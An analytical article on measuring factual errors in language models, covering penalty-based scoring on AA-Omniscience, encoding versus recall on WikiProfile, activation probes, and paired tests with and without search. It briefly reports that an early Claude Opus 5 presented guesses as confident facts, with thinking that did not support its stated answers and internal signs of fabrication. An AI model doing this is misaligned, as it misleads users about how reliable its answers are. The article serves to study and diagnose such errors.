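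The number of facts seen once is also a poor guide to some well-known errors. Models often invent references to books and articles, even though a real title tends to appear in several places, such as a personal page, a CV and other people's reference lists. Kalai and colleagues raise this case and answer that a lower limit on errors doesn't rule out additional ones. They suggest that neural networks are less reliable than databases for storing titles. Their answer is reasonable, but it means an evaluator can't use the theorem to predict which facts a finished model will get wrong.

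The claim about grading has a bigger gap in its evidence. Accuracy rewards guessing as a matter of simple arithmetic, but neither paper tests whether this reward is the main reason that deployed models guess, which depends on how companies train and select them. Developers could test this by training otherwise identical models towards different scores and comparing the results.

Some evidence suggests that grading only partly explains why models guess. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini although it was slightly less accurate than o4-mini on SimpleQA, and presented its higher abstention rate as an improvement. Models from different companies also differ enormously in how often they guess, even though the companies face much the same public leaderboards, so decisions within each company must account for much of the difference. Kalai and colleagues could reply that all of the models would guess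 less without accuracy-based leaderboards, which is also compatible with the evidence so far.

### Problems with penalising errors

Any penalty assumes that a wrong answer does a certain amount of harm. Kalai and colleagues contrast an invented meaning for an acronym, which may do little harm, with a wrong capacity limit for a lift. The direction of the error can also matter, since overstating a lift's capacity is more dangerous than understating it. No single value of $L$ suits all these cases, so it is better to report results for several penalties, such as 0, 1, 3 and 9, and let readers pick the one that best suits their own use.

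A model can also avoid all penalties by refusing every question. When Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, so a model that refused everything would have scored zero and finished fourth. Artificial Analysis disclosed this problem and noted that no real model came close to doing this, since even the most cautious one attempted 42% of the questions. It suggested that a future version might subtract only half a point for an error. A model that answered everything and was right half the time would then score 25 instead of 0, on a scale where a perfect score is 100, and a model that refused everything would still score 0. However, the change would also lower the confidence a model needs before guessing raises its expected score, from 50% to 33%.

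It is hard to tell from the net score alone whether a low score is due to ignorance or guessing. At launch, GPT-5 at high effort answered 39% of the questions correctly, and Claude 4.5 Haiku, a much smaller model, answered only 16% correctly. But GPT-5 had a guess rate of 81% and Haiku one of 26%, which gives net scores of about −10 and −6. Haiku therefore ranked higher despite knowing far less. That ranking is right for someone who relies on unchecked answers and considers an error as bad as a correct answer is good, but someone who checks every answer might prefer GPT-5.

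Open rubrics also have a drawback, because people rarely tell a chatbot how confident it has to be before answering. Kalai and colleagues concede that an ordinary prompt is closer to real use. A test with stated penalties measures whether a model can control its guessing when told to, which may matter more to a developer who can write a product's system prompt. A test with ordinary prompts measures what the model does by default, which is more informative for someone choosing an app to use as it is.

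All of these scores also treat every error the same, whether an answer misses a date by a day or by a century. They give no credit for a useful hedge, such as giving the right decade and saying that the exact year is uncertain.

### Current AA-Omniscience results

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported a guess rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting. In late October, it had reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, also at maximum effort, and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. When Gemini 4 Argon fails to answer a question correctly, it almost always abstains or gives a partial answer, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra gives a wrong answer more than half the time.

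These guess rates are shares of the questions a model didn't answer correctly, not of all questions. If Claude Opus 5.5 had an accuracy of 66%, it would have failed to answer 34% of the questions correctly, and a guess rate of 50% would mean it answered 17% of all questions wrongly. At the same accuracy, a guess rate of 59% would give wrong answers to about 20% of all questions, and a rate of 4% to just over 1%. The models' accuracies differ, so comparing their shares of wrong answers requires each model's own accuracy.

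The results also aren't directly comparable with those from the 2025 launch. Version 1.1 has fewer questions, and Artificial Analysis has replaced the grader, so a fall in the guess rate since launch could come from the model or from either of these changes.

Rankings still depend heavily on the measure. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Claude Fable 5 came first on both accuracy and net score at its release, but 15th in the article's ranking of models by how rarely they guess. Fable 5 answered so many questions correctly that guessing on the rest did little damage to its net score. On a harder set of questions, the same tendency to guess would lower its score more.

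### Two Anthropic system cards

Anthropic reports the net score as a number between −1 and 1. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, it gives a score of 0.49 on the public AA-Omniscience questions, between the scores of Claude Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models. Accuracy was "11% higher" than for Opus 4.8, and the hallucination rate was "6% higher". The wording could mean either percentage points or relative increases.

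If these differences are in percentage points, Opus 5 gives 11 more correct answers and 6 more wrong ones than Opus 4.8 for every 100 questions. When a correct answer scores 1 and an error scores $-L$, the change is an improvement if $11-6L>0$, or if $L$ is below about 1.8. The answering threshold leads to the same result, because a penalty of about 1.8 makes answering worthwhile only above 65% confidence, and 11 of Opus 5's 17 additional answers, or 65%, are right. For a use that calls for a penalty of 3, Opus 4.8 would be the better model on these questions.

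If the increases are relative, and Opus 5 got 65% right and 16% wrong (an invented split that fits its net score), then Opus 4.8 got about 58.6% right and 15.1% wrong. Opus 5 would gain more than 6 points of correct answers and add less than one point of errors, making it the better choice unless the penalty for an error were about seven times the credit for a correct answer. According to the card's summary, Opus 5 hallucinates factual claims "slightly more" than Opus 4.8, which fits this reading better but isn't conclusive.

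Opus 4.8's net score would be about 0.44 on either reading. A 5-point gain is close to the margin of error for a 600-question test, so the improvement in the net score is uncertain.

Anthropic's September card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a net score of 0.57. This is slightly below Mythos 5's score, though the difference is within the error bars, and higher than that of any other Claude model.

Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5, but the net score hardly changed, so correct and wrong answers must have increased by nearly the same amount. In effect, Mythos 5.1 answered some questions on which Mythos 5 would have abstained, and got about half of them right. Mythos 5.1 is therefore the better model on this test if errors matter little, but Mythos 5 is probably better if an error counts three times as much as a correct answer.

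## Finding out why a wrong answer was wrong

When a model answers the World Cup question with "Virgil van Dijk", it may have failed to encode the correct answer, or encoded it but failed to recall it. In either case, the model may also have shown signs of doubt in its thinking or internal activity but still given its answer as if it were certain.

The right remedy depends on the cause. More training data or a larger model can supply a missing fact. Thinking, or training that improves recall, can help a model reach a fact it already has. A model that presents guesses as facts needs training that stops rewarding guesses.

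A model may also have stored something false. In *PRISM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models on 9,448 items for four kinds of failure: missing knowledge, false or outdated knowledge, reasoning errors, and errors in following instructions. They used different questions for each kind, so their results show which kinds a model is prone to, but not why it got a particular question wrong. None of the three common remedies they tried gave stable improvements across all four kinds, which is a good reason to diagnose errors before trying to fix them.

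### Ten questions about one fact

The most detailed attempt to separate missing facts from unreached ones is *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, by Nitay Calderon, Gal Yona and colleagues at Google. They built WikiProfile, a set of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions about each. One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. Its ten questions are:

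| Task | What the model receives | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | The opening of the Wikipedia article, up to the words "along with bassist" | Bobby Paterson |
| Question in context | The same opening, then a question asking for the bassist's name | Bobby Paterson |
| Direct question (two wordings) | Only a question asking which bassist formed Love and Money with the three others | Bobby Paterson |
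| Reverse question (two wordings) | Only a question asking which band Paterson formed with the three others | Love and Money |
| Multiple choice (four versions) | Each direct and reverse question, with four options | As above |

Calderon and colleagues collected eight answers to every question from each of 13 models, with thinking on and with thinking off. A question's grade is the number of correct answers divided by the total number of correct and incorrect answers, leaving out abstentions and partially correct answers. The model passes the question if the grade is above 0.5.

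A model encodes a fact if, with thinking off, it passes either of the two tasks that include the article's opening. It knows a fact if it passes all four of the direct and reverse questions. For example, a model might complete the sentence about Paterson correctly seven times out of eight and pass both direct questions, but name the right band only twice out of eight on the reverse ones. Such a model encodes the fact but doesn't know it. If it passes all four questions with thinking on, the fact counts as "recall with thinking". If it still fails one of them, the fact counts as a recall failure.

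The researchers sorted every fact into one of five such profiles. The table gives the percentage of facts in each for four of the models:

| Profile | Encoded | Known | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
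| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98% of the facts and GPT-5 encoded 95%. But without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26% of all the facts and GPT-5 failed to recall 34%. With thinking, these figures fell to 11% and 12%. The figures with thinking are slightly too low because they leave out facts that a model recalled without thinking but got wrong with it. GPT-5 had encoded about three quarters of the facts it couldn't recall either with or without thinking.

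The researchers conclude that making a model larger improves storage more than recall. In the Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% to 23% between the smallest model and the largest, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. But the smallest model had encoded so few facts that it could have few recall failures. Recall in this family improved a great deal with size, as the share of encoded facts that the model recalled directly rose from about 6% to 47%.

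### Rare facts and reversed questions

Language models can fail to recall rare facts they have stored, though researchers often attribute errors on rare facts to a lack of storage. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-viewed and least-viewed fifths of their Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. It directly recalled 84.6% of the popular facts it had encoded, but only 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded. Thinking added 11.3 points for popular facts and 20.1 for rare ones, which narrowed the gap without closing it.

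Popular facts are probably easier to recall because the training text mentions them more often and in more ways. If so, adding varied text about rare facts could help a model recall those facts even when it has already encoded them. In an August 2026 summary of *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon and Yona suggest that future gains may depend less on making models larger or adding data, but their results don't rule out more data as a remedy for poor recall.

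A model trained on "A is B" also often can't answer a question that gives B and asks for A, a weakness known as the reversal curse. GPT-5 answered both direct questions correctly for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded and both reverse questions for 74%. With thinking on, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2. The encoding tasks have the same answer as the direct questions, which could bias this comparison, but reverse questions were also harder when the researchers included facts the models had not encoded.

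With four options, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that the models have stored the link in both directions and only fail to recall it. They may be right, but a model can also answer a multiple-choice question by eliminating options. In the Love and Money example, one of the wrong options for the reverse question is Friends Again, which a model can rule out because the question names it as the members' former band.

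### Does passing the encoding test show knowledge?

The definitions make recall look worse than encoding, because a model counts as encoding a fact if it passes either of two tasks, but counts as knowing it only if it passes all four questions. GPT-5 passed all four on about 65% of the facts it had encoded, so by this standard it failed to recall the other 35% directly. Most closed-book tests use questions in only one direction. On the direct questions alone, GPT-5 failed on about 17%.

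A model might also pass the encoding test by guessing from the context. The researchers tried to remove facts that a reader could guess, and Gemma 3 1B encoded only 14%, so the passages don't give the answers away to a weak model. A stronger model may be better at guessing. If a model passes on a share $o$ of the facts, and the context lets it guess a share $g$ of those it has not stored, the share it has really stored is

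$$e=\frac{o-g}{1-g}.$$

If the models could guess half of the facts they had not stored, GPT-5's figure would fall from 95% to about 91%, and Gemma 3 27B's from 76% to 53%. Guessing therefore has little effect on the claim that leading models store nearly all of these facts, but it could matter a lot for weaker models. An evaluator can estimate $g$ by using passages about events after the model's cutoff.

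It is harder to tell whether a model that completes the sentence knows the fact or has only memorised the words. Calderon and colleagues define encoding as memorisation, since they can't inspect the weights of commercial models. Asking a question at the end of the passage partly checks for knowledge, but the model still sees the original text. The evidence is better for most of the facts, because the models also answered questions that didn't include the passage. For the 11% or 12% that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 never recalled, a correct completion shows that the weights retain something of the training text, but not that the model could ever use the fact in another context.

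The paper's other controls are good. The main findings held at five other pass marks, including one of 0.99. Resampling the answers showed that eight per question were enough to estimate the share of questions passed to within about half a percentage point. None of 104 statistical tests found a significant difference in that share between the two wordings of a question, though gains on some facts could have cancelled losses on others. The researchers also checked 237 facts on which four leading models had all failed at least one question, and removed 43 that were faulty. They found three more errors in a separate sample of 50 difficult facts, so faulty questions probably account for a small part of the remaining recall failures.

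The main limitation is that all the facts come from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, a standard source of training text. Even the most obscure subjects in the sample have their own article. The 95–98% figure may therefore not apply to building regulations, small companies or local history. Encoding failures are probably more common on a test such as AA-Omniscience, which draws on specialist documents.

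### Why thinking helps

In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had encoded but did not know directly, but only 5–15% of the facts they had not encoded. This would be expected if thinking helps a model find stored facts. But difficulty may explain part of the difference, since a fact that a model can't produce even in its original context is likely to be harder in every way.

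Models trained to think gave correct answers more consistently with thinking on. More varied answers alone would not explain this, because they would only make it more likely that one of the eight was right by luck. The three larger Gemma 3 models, which were not trained to think and were only prompted to reason step by step, were more often right at least once but less often consistently right. Evaluators therefore shouldn't treat a step-by-step prompt as equivalent to built-in thinking.

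Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested whether thinking helps because of its content or only because of the extra computation. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with filler of the same length, the sentence "Let me think" repeated over and over. Accuracy on SimpleQA Verified was 20.6% without thinking and 26.2% with the filler. Ordinary thinking gave 27.9% in another part of the study, so extra computation seems to explain most of the gain when a model gives a single answer. More filler helped only up to about 2,000 tokens.

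But the content of the thinking matters too, because filler never fully matched real thinking when Gekhman and colleagues allowed up to 100 attempts per question. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model wrongly answered "Jitari Malla" with thinking off. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and reached the right one, Birendra. The researchers took the facts from its thinking, removed the one that revealed the answer, and supplied the rest with thinking off, and the model again answered correctly. When they supplied filler of similar length instead, it wrongly named the seventh king.

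Recalling related facts can also mislead a model, because some of them may be false. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of final answers were right when every checkable fact in the thinking was true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Part of this gap arises because hard questions lead to more errors in both the thinking and the answer. Across different attempts at the same question, false facts were still associated with wrong answers, but less strongly.

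Even with thinking on, a test may not show everything a model can recall. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained to think don't, by default, think as well as they can on questions that depend on memory. Telling them to think step by step can help, as can reinforcement learning (training that rewards correct answers) on factual questions.

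### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers who can inspect a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, can look for knowledge that never appears in its answers. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) did this with three open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, collected 1,000 answers to each, and added the reference answer if it was missing.

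They then measured how well different methods ranked the candidate answers. The score for a question is

$$K=\frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer ranks above the wrong one}}{\text{all pairs of a correct and a wrong answer}}.$$

Some methods used only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of producing an answer or of replying "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. The internal method was a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations from other questions to tell correct answers from wrong ones. The probe's average score was higher than the best output-based method's for every model and type of question. The relative gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

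One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 76%, probably because BMW makes an engine called the B58, and never produced the reference answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 attempts. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first and "Volvo", which also counted as correct, second, but gave "Volvo Buses" only a 46.5% chance of being correct. The activations contained enough information for the probe to rank the right answer above the others, but not enough for it to rate that answer as probably correct.

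On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one although the model had never produced it, so repeated sampling alone would have missed these facts. Some of these rankings may be luck, since a random ranking puts the right answer above five wrong ones one time in six. The models are also small and old by current standards, and Gekhman and colleagues say they avoided larger ones because of the compute they require.

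*Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) provides broader evidence that activations contain information about truth. It compares 18 methods of judging whether a statement is true, using three models and nine datasets, some of them with statements written by people. Methods based on activations often did better than those based on output probabilities. However, trained probes are often less accurate on material unlike their training data, so an evaluator has to test a probe on the kind of facts it will be used for.

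A probe that detects a false statement doesn't show that the model knows the true one. A model may contain some signal that "van Dijk" is a guess without having stored the correct answer, "Weghorst". The same limit applies to Anthropic's finding that an early version of Claude Opus 5 sometimes represented content internally as a fabrication while producing invented facts.

That finding comes from a tool that Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed at Anthropic and described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). One language model turns an activation into a short description, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, not for true descriptions. The descriptions usually get the general theme right but can include false details, such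 as naming a king when the text mentioned only his dynasty. A claim is more reliable when it appears in the descriptions for several neighbouring words.

Researchers can't directly check whether a model "believed" that it was inventing something, but they can test whether a description corresponds to something that affects the output. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description of a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" and put the resulting change into the model's activations, the rhyme changed about half the time. A similar experiment on fabrications could test whether the internal signal can be used to make a model abstain. Until someone runs one, the readouts only suggest that some invented answers are accompanied by a usable signal.

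A model's thinking text can provide more direct evidence. Anthropic reviewed summaries of about 1.5 million episodes from the last phase of Opus 5's training and found that the model tended to give confident answers that its thinking didn't support. On a puzzle about folding a cube, the model settled on option B as a guess in its thinking, but claimed in its answer that only B kept the diagonals consistent. Most of the cases were mathematical, so they don't show how common the problem is on factual questions. An evaluator can still look for the same mismatch between thinking and answer on those questions.

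### Adding a diagnosis to a closed-book test

A closed-book score, corrected for lucky guesses, is a lower bound on how much a model has encoded. On WikiProfile, Gemini 3 Pro directly recalled 72% of the facts but had encoded 98%. Better cues might have brought out a few more, so even a failed encoding test doesn't prove that a fact is absent.

To estimate why a model makes errors, an evaluator can take a random sample of its wrong answers and ask further questions about each fact:

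1. Ask the original question eight more times. A model that is right 20% of the time will give at least one correct answer in 83% of such sets.
2. Reword the question and reverse it. For the World Cup question, the reverse could ask which team Weghorst scored against.
3. Repeat the questions with thinking switched on, or off if it was on before.
4. Offer four options, changing their order each time.
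5. Supply a passage that stops just before the answer, such as a match report cut off before the scorer's name.
6. Ask again with a stated penalty for errors and permission to abstain, and compare any visible thinking with the answer.

The multiple-choice and passage steps need a control, because a model can pass them without having stored the fact. If it guesses at random among four options each time, it has about a 3% chance of getting more than half of eight attempts right. If it picks the same plausible option every time, it has about a 25% chance. The evaluator should run the same steps on facts from after the model's cutoff and see how often it passes.

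The results point to different causes:

| Result | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Right on most repeats | Chance variation | Taking the most common of several answers |
| Right with thinking or a different wording | Weak recall | Thinking, or training on more varied questions |
| Right only with options or a passage, and more often than on the control facts | Stored but not reached | Training that improves recall |
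| Different wrong answers at every step | Probably not stored | More training data or a larger model |
| The same wrong answer at every step | A stored falsehood, or a faulty reference answer | Checking the sources, then correcting the data |
| Abstains when errors carry a penalty | A guess presented as fact | Prompts or training that favour abstention |

The last result can occur with any of the others. For example, a model may fail to recall a fact and also fail to indicate that its answer is a guess, so the developer has two problems to fix.

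Calderon and colleagues put the cost of all ten questions, with eight answers each and both thinking settings, at about $500 for a leading model. At that rate, testing 200 facts would cost less than $50, not counting the work of writing the questions. If 12% of the 200 were recall failures, the margin of error would be about 4.5 percentage points either way. That would be precise enough to show whether a model's errors come mostly from storage or from recall, but not to compare two similar models.

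## Repeating the test with search switched on

Search will correct some of a model's closed-book errors and may introduce new ones, so diagnosing the original errors doesn't show how many would remain in a product that can search. To find out, an evaluator can ask the same questions again with search on and compare the two sets of answers question by question.

### Changing only the search

Both runs should use the same model, questions, instructions, thinking effort and grader. The instructions are the easiest part to get wrong. If the model must give a best guess in the closed-book run but may answer "I don't know" in the search run, the difference between the scores will partly reflect the instructions.

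The evaluator also has to decide how to provide search. One option is to run the searches in advance and give every model the same results with the question, which mainly tests how well each model reads. The other is to give the model a search tool and let it choose its own queries. This is closer to how most products work, but the score then also depends on whether the model searches at all.

With search on, a model may find the answer key, because copies of public question sets are on the web. The evaluator should block the sites that host these copies and check the logs for visits to any that were missed. Web pages also change, so the evaluator should run all the models within a few days of each other and save the text of every page they open.

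### Four outcomes for each question

Each question ends up in one of four cells: right in both runs, repaired by search, spoiled by search, or wrong in both. The change in accuracy is the repaired share minus the spoiled share, so very different results can produce the same average. Here are two invented models on 1,000 questions, with abstentions counted as wrong for now:

| | Model P | Model Q |
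|---|---|---|
| Right in both | 580 | 480 |
| Repaired by search | 220 | 320 |
| Spoiled by search | 20 | 120 |
| Wrong in both | 180 | 80 |
| Accuracy without search | 60% | 60% |
| Accuracy with search | 80% | 80% |

Both models gained 20 points with search switched on. Search corrected 80% of the answers Q had got wrong without it, but only 55% of P's. It also turned 20% of Q's correct answers into wrong ones, compared with only 3% of P's. P's developer should work on how the model finds and reads sources. Q already does that well, and would reach 90% accuracy if it lost as few correct answers as P.

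Some questions change cells by chance. If a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, two closed-book runs would put about 25 of them in the "repaired" cell and another 25 in the "spoiled" cell. P's 20 spoiled answers could therefore be due to chance alone. Running the closed-book test a second time gives the number of answers that change without search, which can be compared with the number that change when search is added.

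It also helps to count abstentions separately, which turns the four cells into nine. If a model abstains on a question without search and answers it wrongly with search, its accuracy is the same in both runs, but its users are worse off. Do, Taleka and colleagues (2026) saw signs of this in *IRB*. When they gave GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini more retrieved documents per question, both models abstained less, so they gave more correct answers and more wrong ones.

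### Errors that remain when documents are available

IRB generates questions automatically from Wikipedia sentences that cite a source. Software checks that the cited page supports the sentence, breaks the sentence into linked facts and hides one. A language model then writes a question whose answer is the hidden fact. One question is which head coach of Mississippi State's women's soccer team had 62 wins, 35 losses and 18 draws from 2019 to 2024. The answer is James Armstrong. In a fifth of the questions, the software has changed a detail such as a name or date, and the model being tested should point out the false premise.

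Do and colleagues put 1,000 of these questions to eight models, first closed-book and then with five documents retrieved from a fixed collection. They then split the questions by whether the model had been right closed-book and whether the five documents included all the supporting ones. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with retrieval for four of the models, leaving out the false-premise questions:

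| Model | Right closed-book, documents found | Right closed-book, documents missing | Not right closed-book, documents found | Not right closed-book, documents missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.9 | 87.9 | 84.4 | 53.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.4 | 68.9 | 87.7 | 52.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94.7 | 90.0 | 86.7 | 54.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.7 | 68.2 | 82.7 | 41.9 |

The second column shows the share of correct closed-book answers that each model lost when given unhelpful documents. GPT-4.1 lost 31% and gpt-oss-120b lost 10%. Do and colleagues conclude that models which have the right answer effectively rely on it when retrieval fails. That describes gpt-oss-120b fairly well, but not GPT-4.1 or Llama 3.3. Each model had only one run per condition, so some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses that the model wouldn't have repeated anyway.

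The third column shows that the eight models each failed to answer, or answered incorrectly, 12% to 18% of these questions even with every supporting document in the prompt. The high scores in the last column suggest that other documents in the collection often contained the answer too, so the label "missing" is imprecise.

When supporting documents were missing, the models abstained far more often, but six of the eight also gave a higher share of wrong answers. GPT-4.1 mini's share rose from 26.3% to 35.3%. Do and colleagues also argue that failed retrieval lowers accuracy without causing more hallucinations, because the models abstain instead, but their figures support this only for GPT-5 mini and Llama 3.3.

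GPT-5 caught 24% of the false premises without retrieved documents and 50.5% with them, but GPT-4.1 mini's rate fell from 10% to 1.5%. One likely reason for the drop is that the retrieved pages match the rest of the question so well that a weaker model answers as if the premise were true.

### HalluHard

Short factual questions are now too easy to test a strong model with search well. GPT-5 with thinking and web search scored 95.1% on SimpleQA, where about 3% of the questions are faulty. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites this result as a reason to build a harder test with longer answers. Maksym Andriushchenko, one of the paper's co-authors, replied to Florian Brand in the argument over whether closed-book tests matter.

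HalluHard has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Another language model plays the user and asks a follow-up question after each of the first two replies, so each conversation has three turns. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

For law, research and medicine, a grader model picks out individual claims and looks up the cited sources, reading the full text where it can, including PDFs. A claim fails if its reference is wrong or doesn't exist, or if the source doesn't support it. In programming, where citations are rare, the grader instead checks whole replies for invented packages, imports and functions, such as "read_jsonl", which the pandas library doesn't have.

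To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 of the opening questions in each of the first three areas and checked up to five claims per reply. They ran two models both with and without search. The figures are failure rates in percent:

| Area | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search | GPT-5.2, thinking on | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
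| Medicine | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Claude Opus 4.5 was the worse of the two models without search, but search halved its average failure rate and it became the better one. Both models have since been replaced, so the rates are mostly of historical interest.

Search seems to have made accuracy worse in two cases, Opus 4.5 on programming and GPT-5.2 on law, but neither result is convincing. With 600 programming replies per run, the 3.3-point difference has a margin of about 5 points either way. The 2.1-point difference in law has a margin of at least 3.4 points. GPT-5.2's failure rate on law also varied between 25.7% and 33.5% across three levels of thinking effort, and was highest at the middle level, so a 2-point change is weak evidence that search did harm.

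News coverage has overstated what the rates mean. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reported that Opus 4.5 with search produced "incorrect information in nearly a third of all cases", but a true claim also fails if the source the model cited doesn't contain it. The closed-book rates are especially hard to interpret as error rates, since the model had to recall both a fact and a particular document that contains it. The rates can also miss false claims, because claims without a citation aren't counted.

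For the research questions, Fan and colleagues separated the two kinds of failure:

| Model | Bad reference | Content not supported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking on | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |

Search almost eliminated bad references for both models, but more than half of GPT-5.2's claims still went beyond what its sources supported. A reader who only checks that a cited paper exists would miss nearly all of these failures.

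Fan and colleagues noticed that GPT-5.2 cited more research papers and Claude more encyclopedia-style pages. Many papers are mainly available as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found, so they had to describe documents they hadn't fully read. Part of Claude's advantage with search may therefore come from citing sources that are easier to read, though some researchers would consider those sources worse for a question about research.

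The grader is reasonably accurate. Its verdicts on content matched the agreed labels of two human annotators 87.9% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. But this check covered only just over 120 claims from ten replies, all about research.

HalluHard's two runs share only the opening question, because the follow-up questions depend on what the model has already written, so the test isn't strictly paired. The claims differ too, so an evaluator can't tell which ones search corrected and which it made wrong. To fill in the four cells for long answers, an evaluator could fix the follow-up questions in advance and list the facts each answer should contain.

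Unlike single questions, the conversations show what happens to errors over several turns. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply appeared again later in the conversation. Failure rates generally rose from turn to turn in the areas that require citations but fell in programming, probably because the follow-up requests there were narrower.

### Finding an answer or confirming one

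A high score with search may still depend heavily on the model's memory. BrowseComp, OpenAI's set of 1,266 questions meant to require long web searches, includes one asking for a place of learning that held a three-day event in 2002 and a graduation ceremony in 2003. A model that recognises the place from such clues can search for its name and confirm the details in a step or two. It gets the same credit for a correct answer as a model that has to find the place by searching.

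*LiveBrowseComp* first measured how often this happens. With all tools removed, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the BrowseComp questions correctly at least once in four attempts, and Kimi K2.6 answered 62.0% of those in a Chinese counterpart. Lucky guesses are unlikely to produce rates this high, even with four attempts, when the answers are specific names. The study found similar closed-book rates on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, but these are weaker evidence because a model can often solve such questions by reasoning, and the exam was never mainly a test of search.

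The researchers then let six models search a fixed collection of documents from which they had removed everything that supported the right answer. Only irrelevant and misleading documents remained. All six did worse than they had with no search at all:

| Model | Closed-book | Search without supporting documents |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
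| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |

According to the paper, this happens because the models mostly guess an answer and then search for support. Over half of all queries relied on information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a search result. When a search returned supporting evidence, the models used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

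This is good evidence that memory guides the search, but the collapse in scores is harder to interpret. The closed-book prompt told models to guess when uncertain. If the search prompt encouraged guessing less strongly, some of the lost answers may be guesses that the models withheld after failing to confirm them. The paper treats that as a fault, on the grounds that a good agent would keep a plausible answer, but it might be an improvement for someone who relies on the answers. The paper doesn't report how many of the lost answers became abstentions and how many became errors, which the nine-cell version of the table would show.

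To keep models from answering from memory, the researchers wrote 335 new questions. Each depends on at least one fact published in the 90 days before they built the set. The facts came from sources such as databases of films, sport, earthquakes and software vulnerabilities. The researchers left out major news events, because developers can add those to a model soon after they happen. They also dropped any question that one of three human testers could solve within half an hour, or that someone could answer from older pages.

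With search, eleven models averaged between 51.4% and 77.3% on BrowseComp, but between 28.0% and 43.2% on the new set. The abstract gives the drop as 25 to 40 points, but individual models' drops range from about 14 to 36. People solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones in about the same time, so the new questions don't seem to be inherently harder.

Memory probably accounts for much of the drop, but it doesn't explain the differences between models very well. GLM 5.1's closed-book score was about half of MiniMax M2.5's, yet its score with search fell by 34 points, slightly more than MiniMax M2.5's 32. Humans and models may also find different things difficult. For example, a person can use a database's own search page, while the models used a search service and a page reader that may handle such sites badly.

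The paper also concludes that rankings on older benchmarks no longer reliably predict performance. It gives a rank correlation of 0.74 between BrowseComp and the new set, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart. Most of the change in rankings comes from one model, DeepSeek v3.2, which rose from last place to sixth. The published scores of the other ten models give a correlation of about 0.92. So BrowseComp exaggerates how well models can search for things they don't know, but it still ranks most of them in roughly the right order.

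Using memory to guide a search can help users get the right answer sooner, but it is a problem for an evaluator who treats the score as a measure of search skill. Running the search benchmark closed-book as well costs little extra and shows how many of its questions a model could answer without searching.

### Failures that a closed-book test can't detect

A paired test shows that search spoiled an answer or failed to repair it. The saved queries and pages show where it went wrong:

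| Failure | What to look for in the logs |
|---|---|
| Bad query | The query leaves out a key detail, repeats a mistake in the question or only rewords an earlier failed query |
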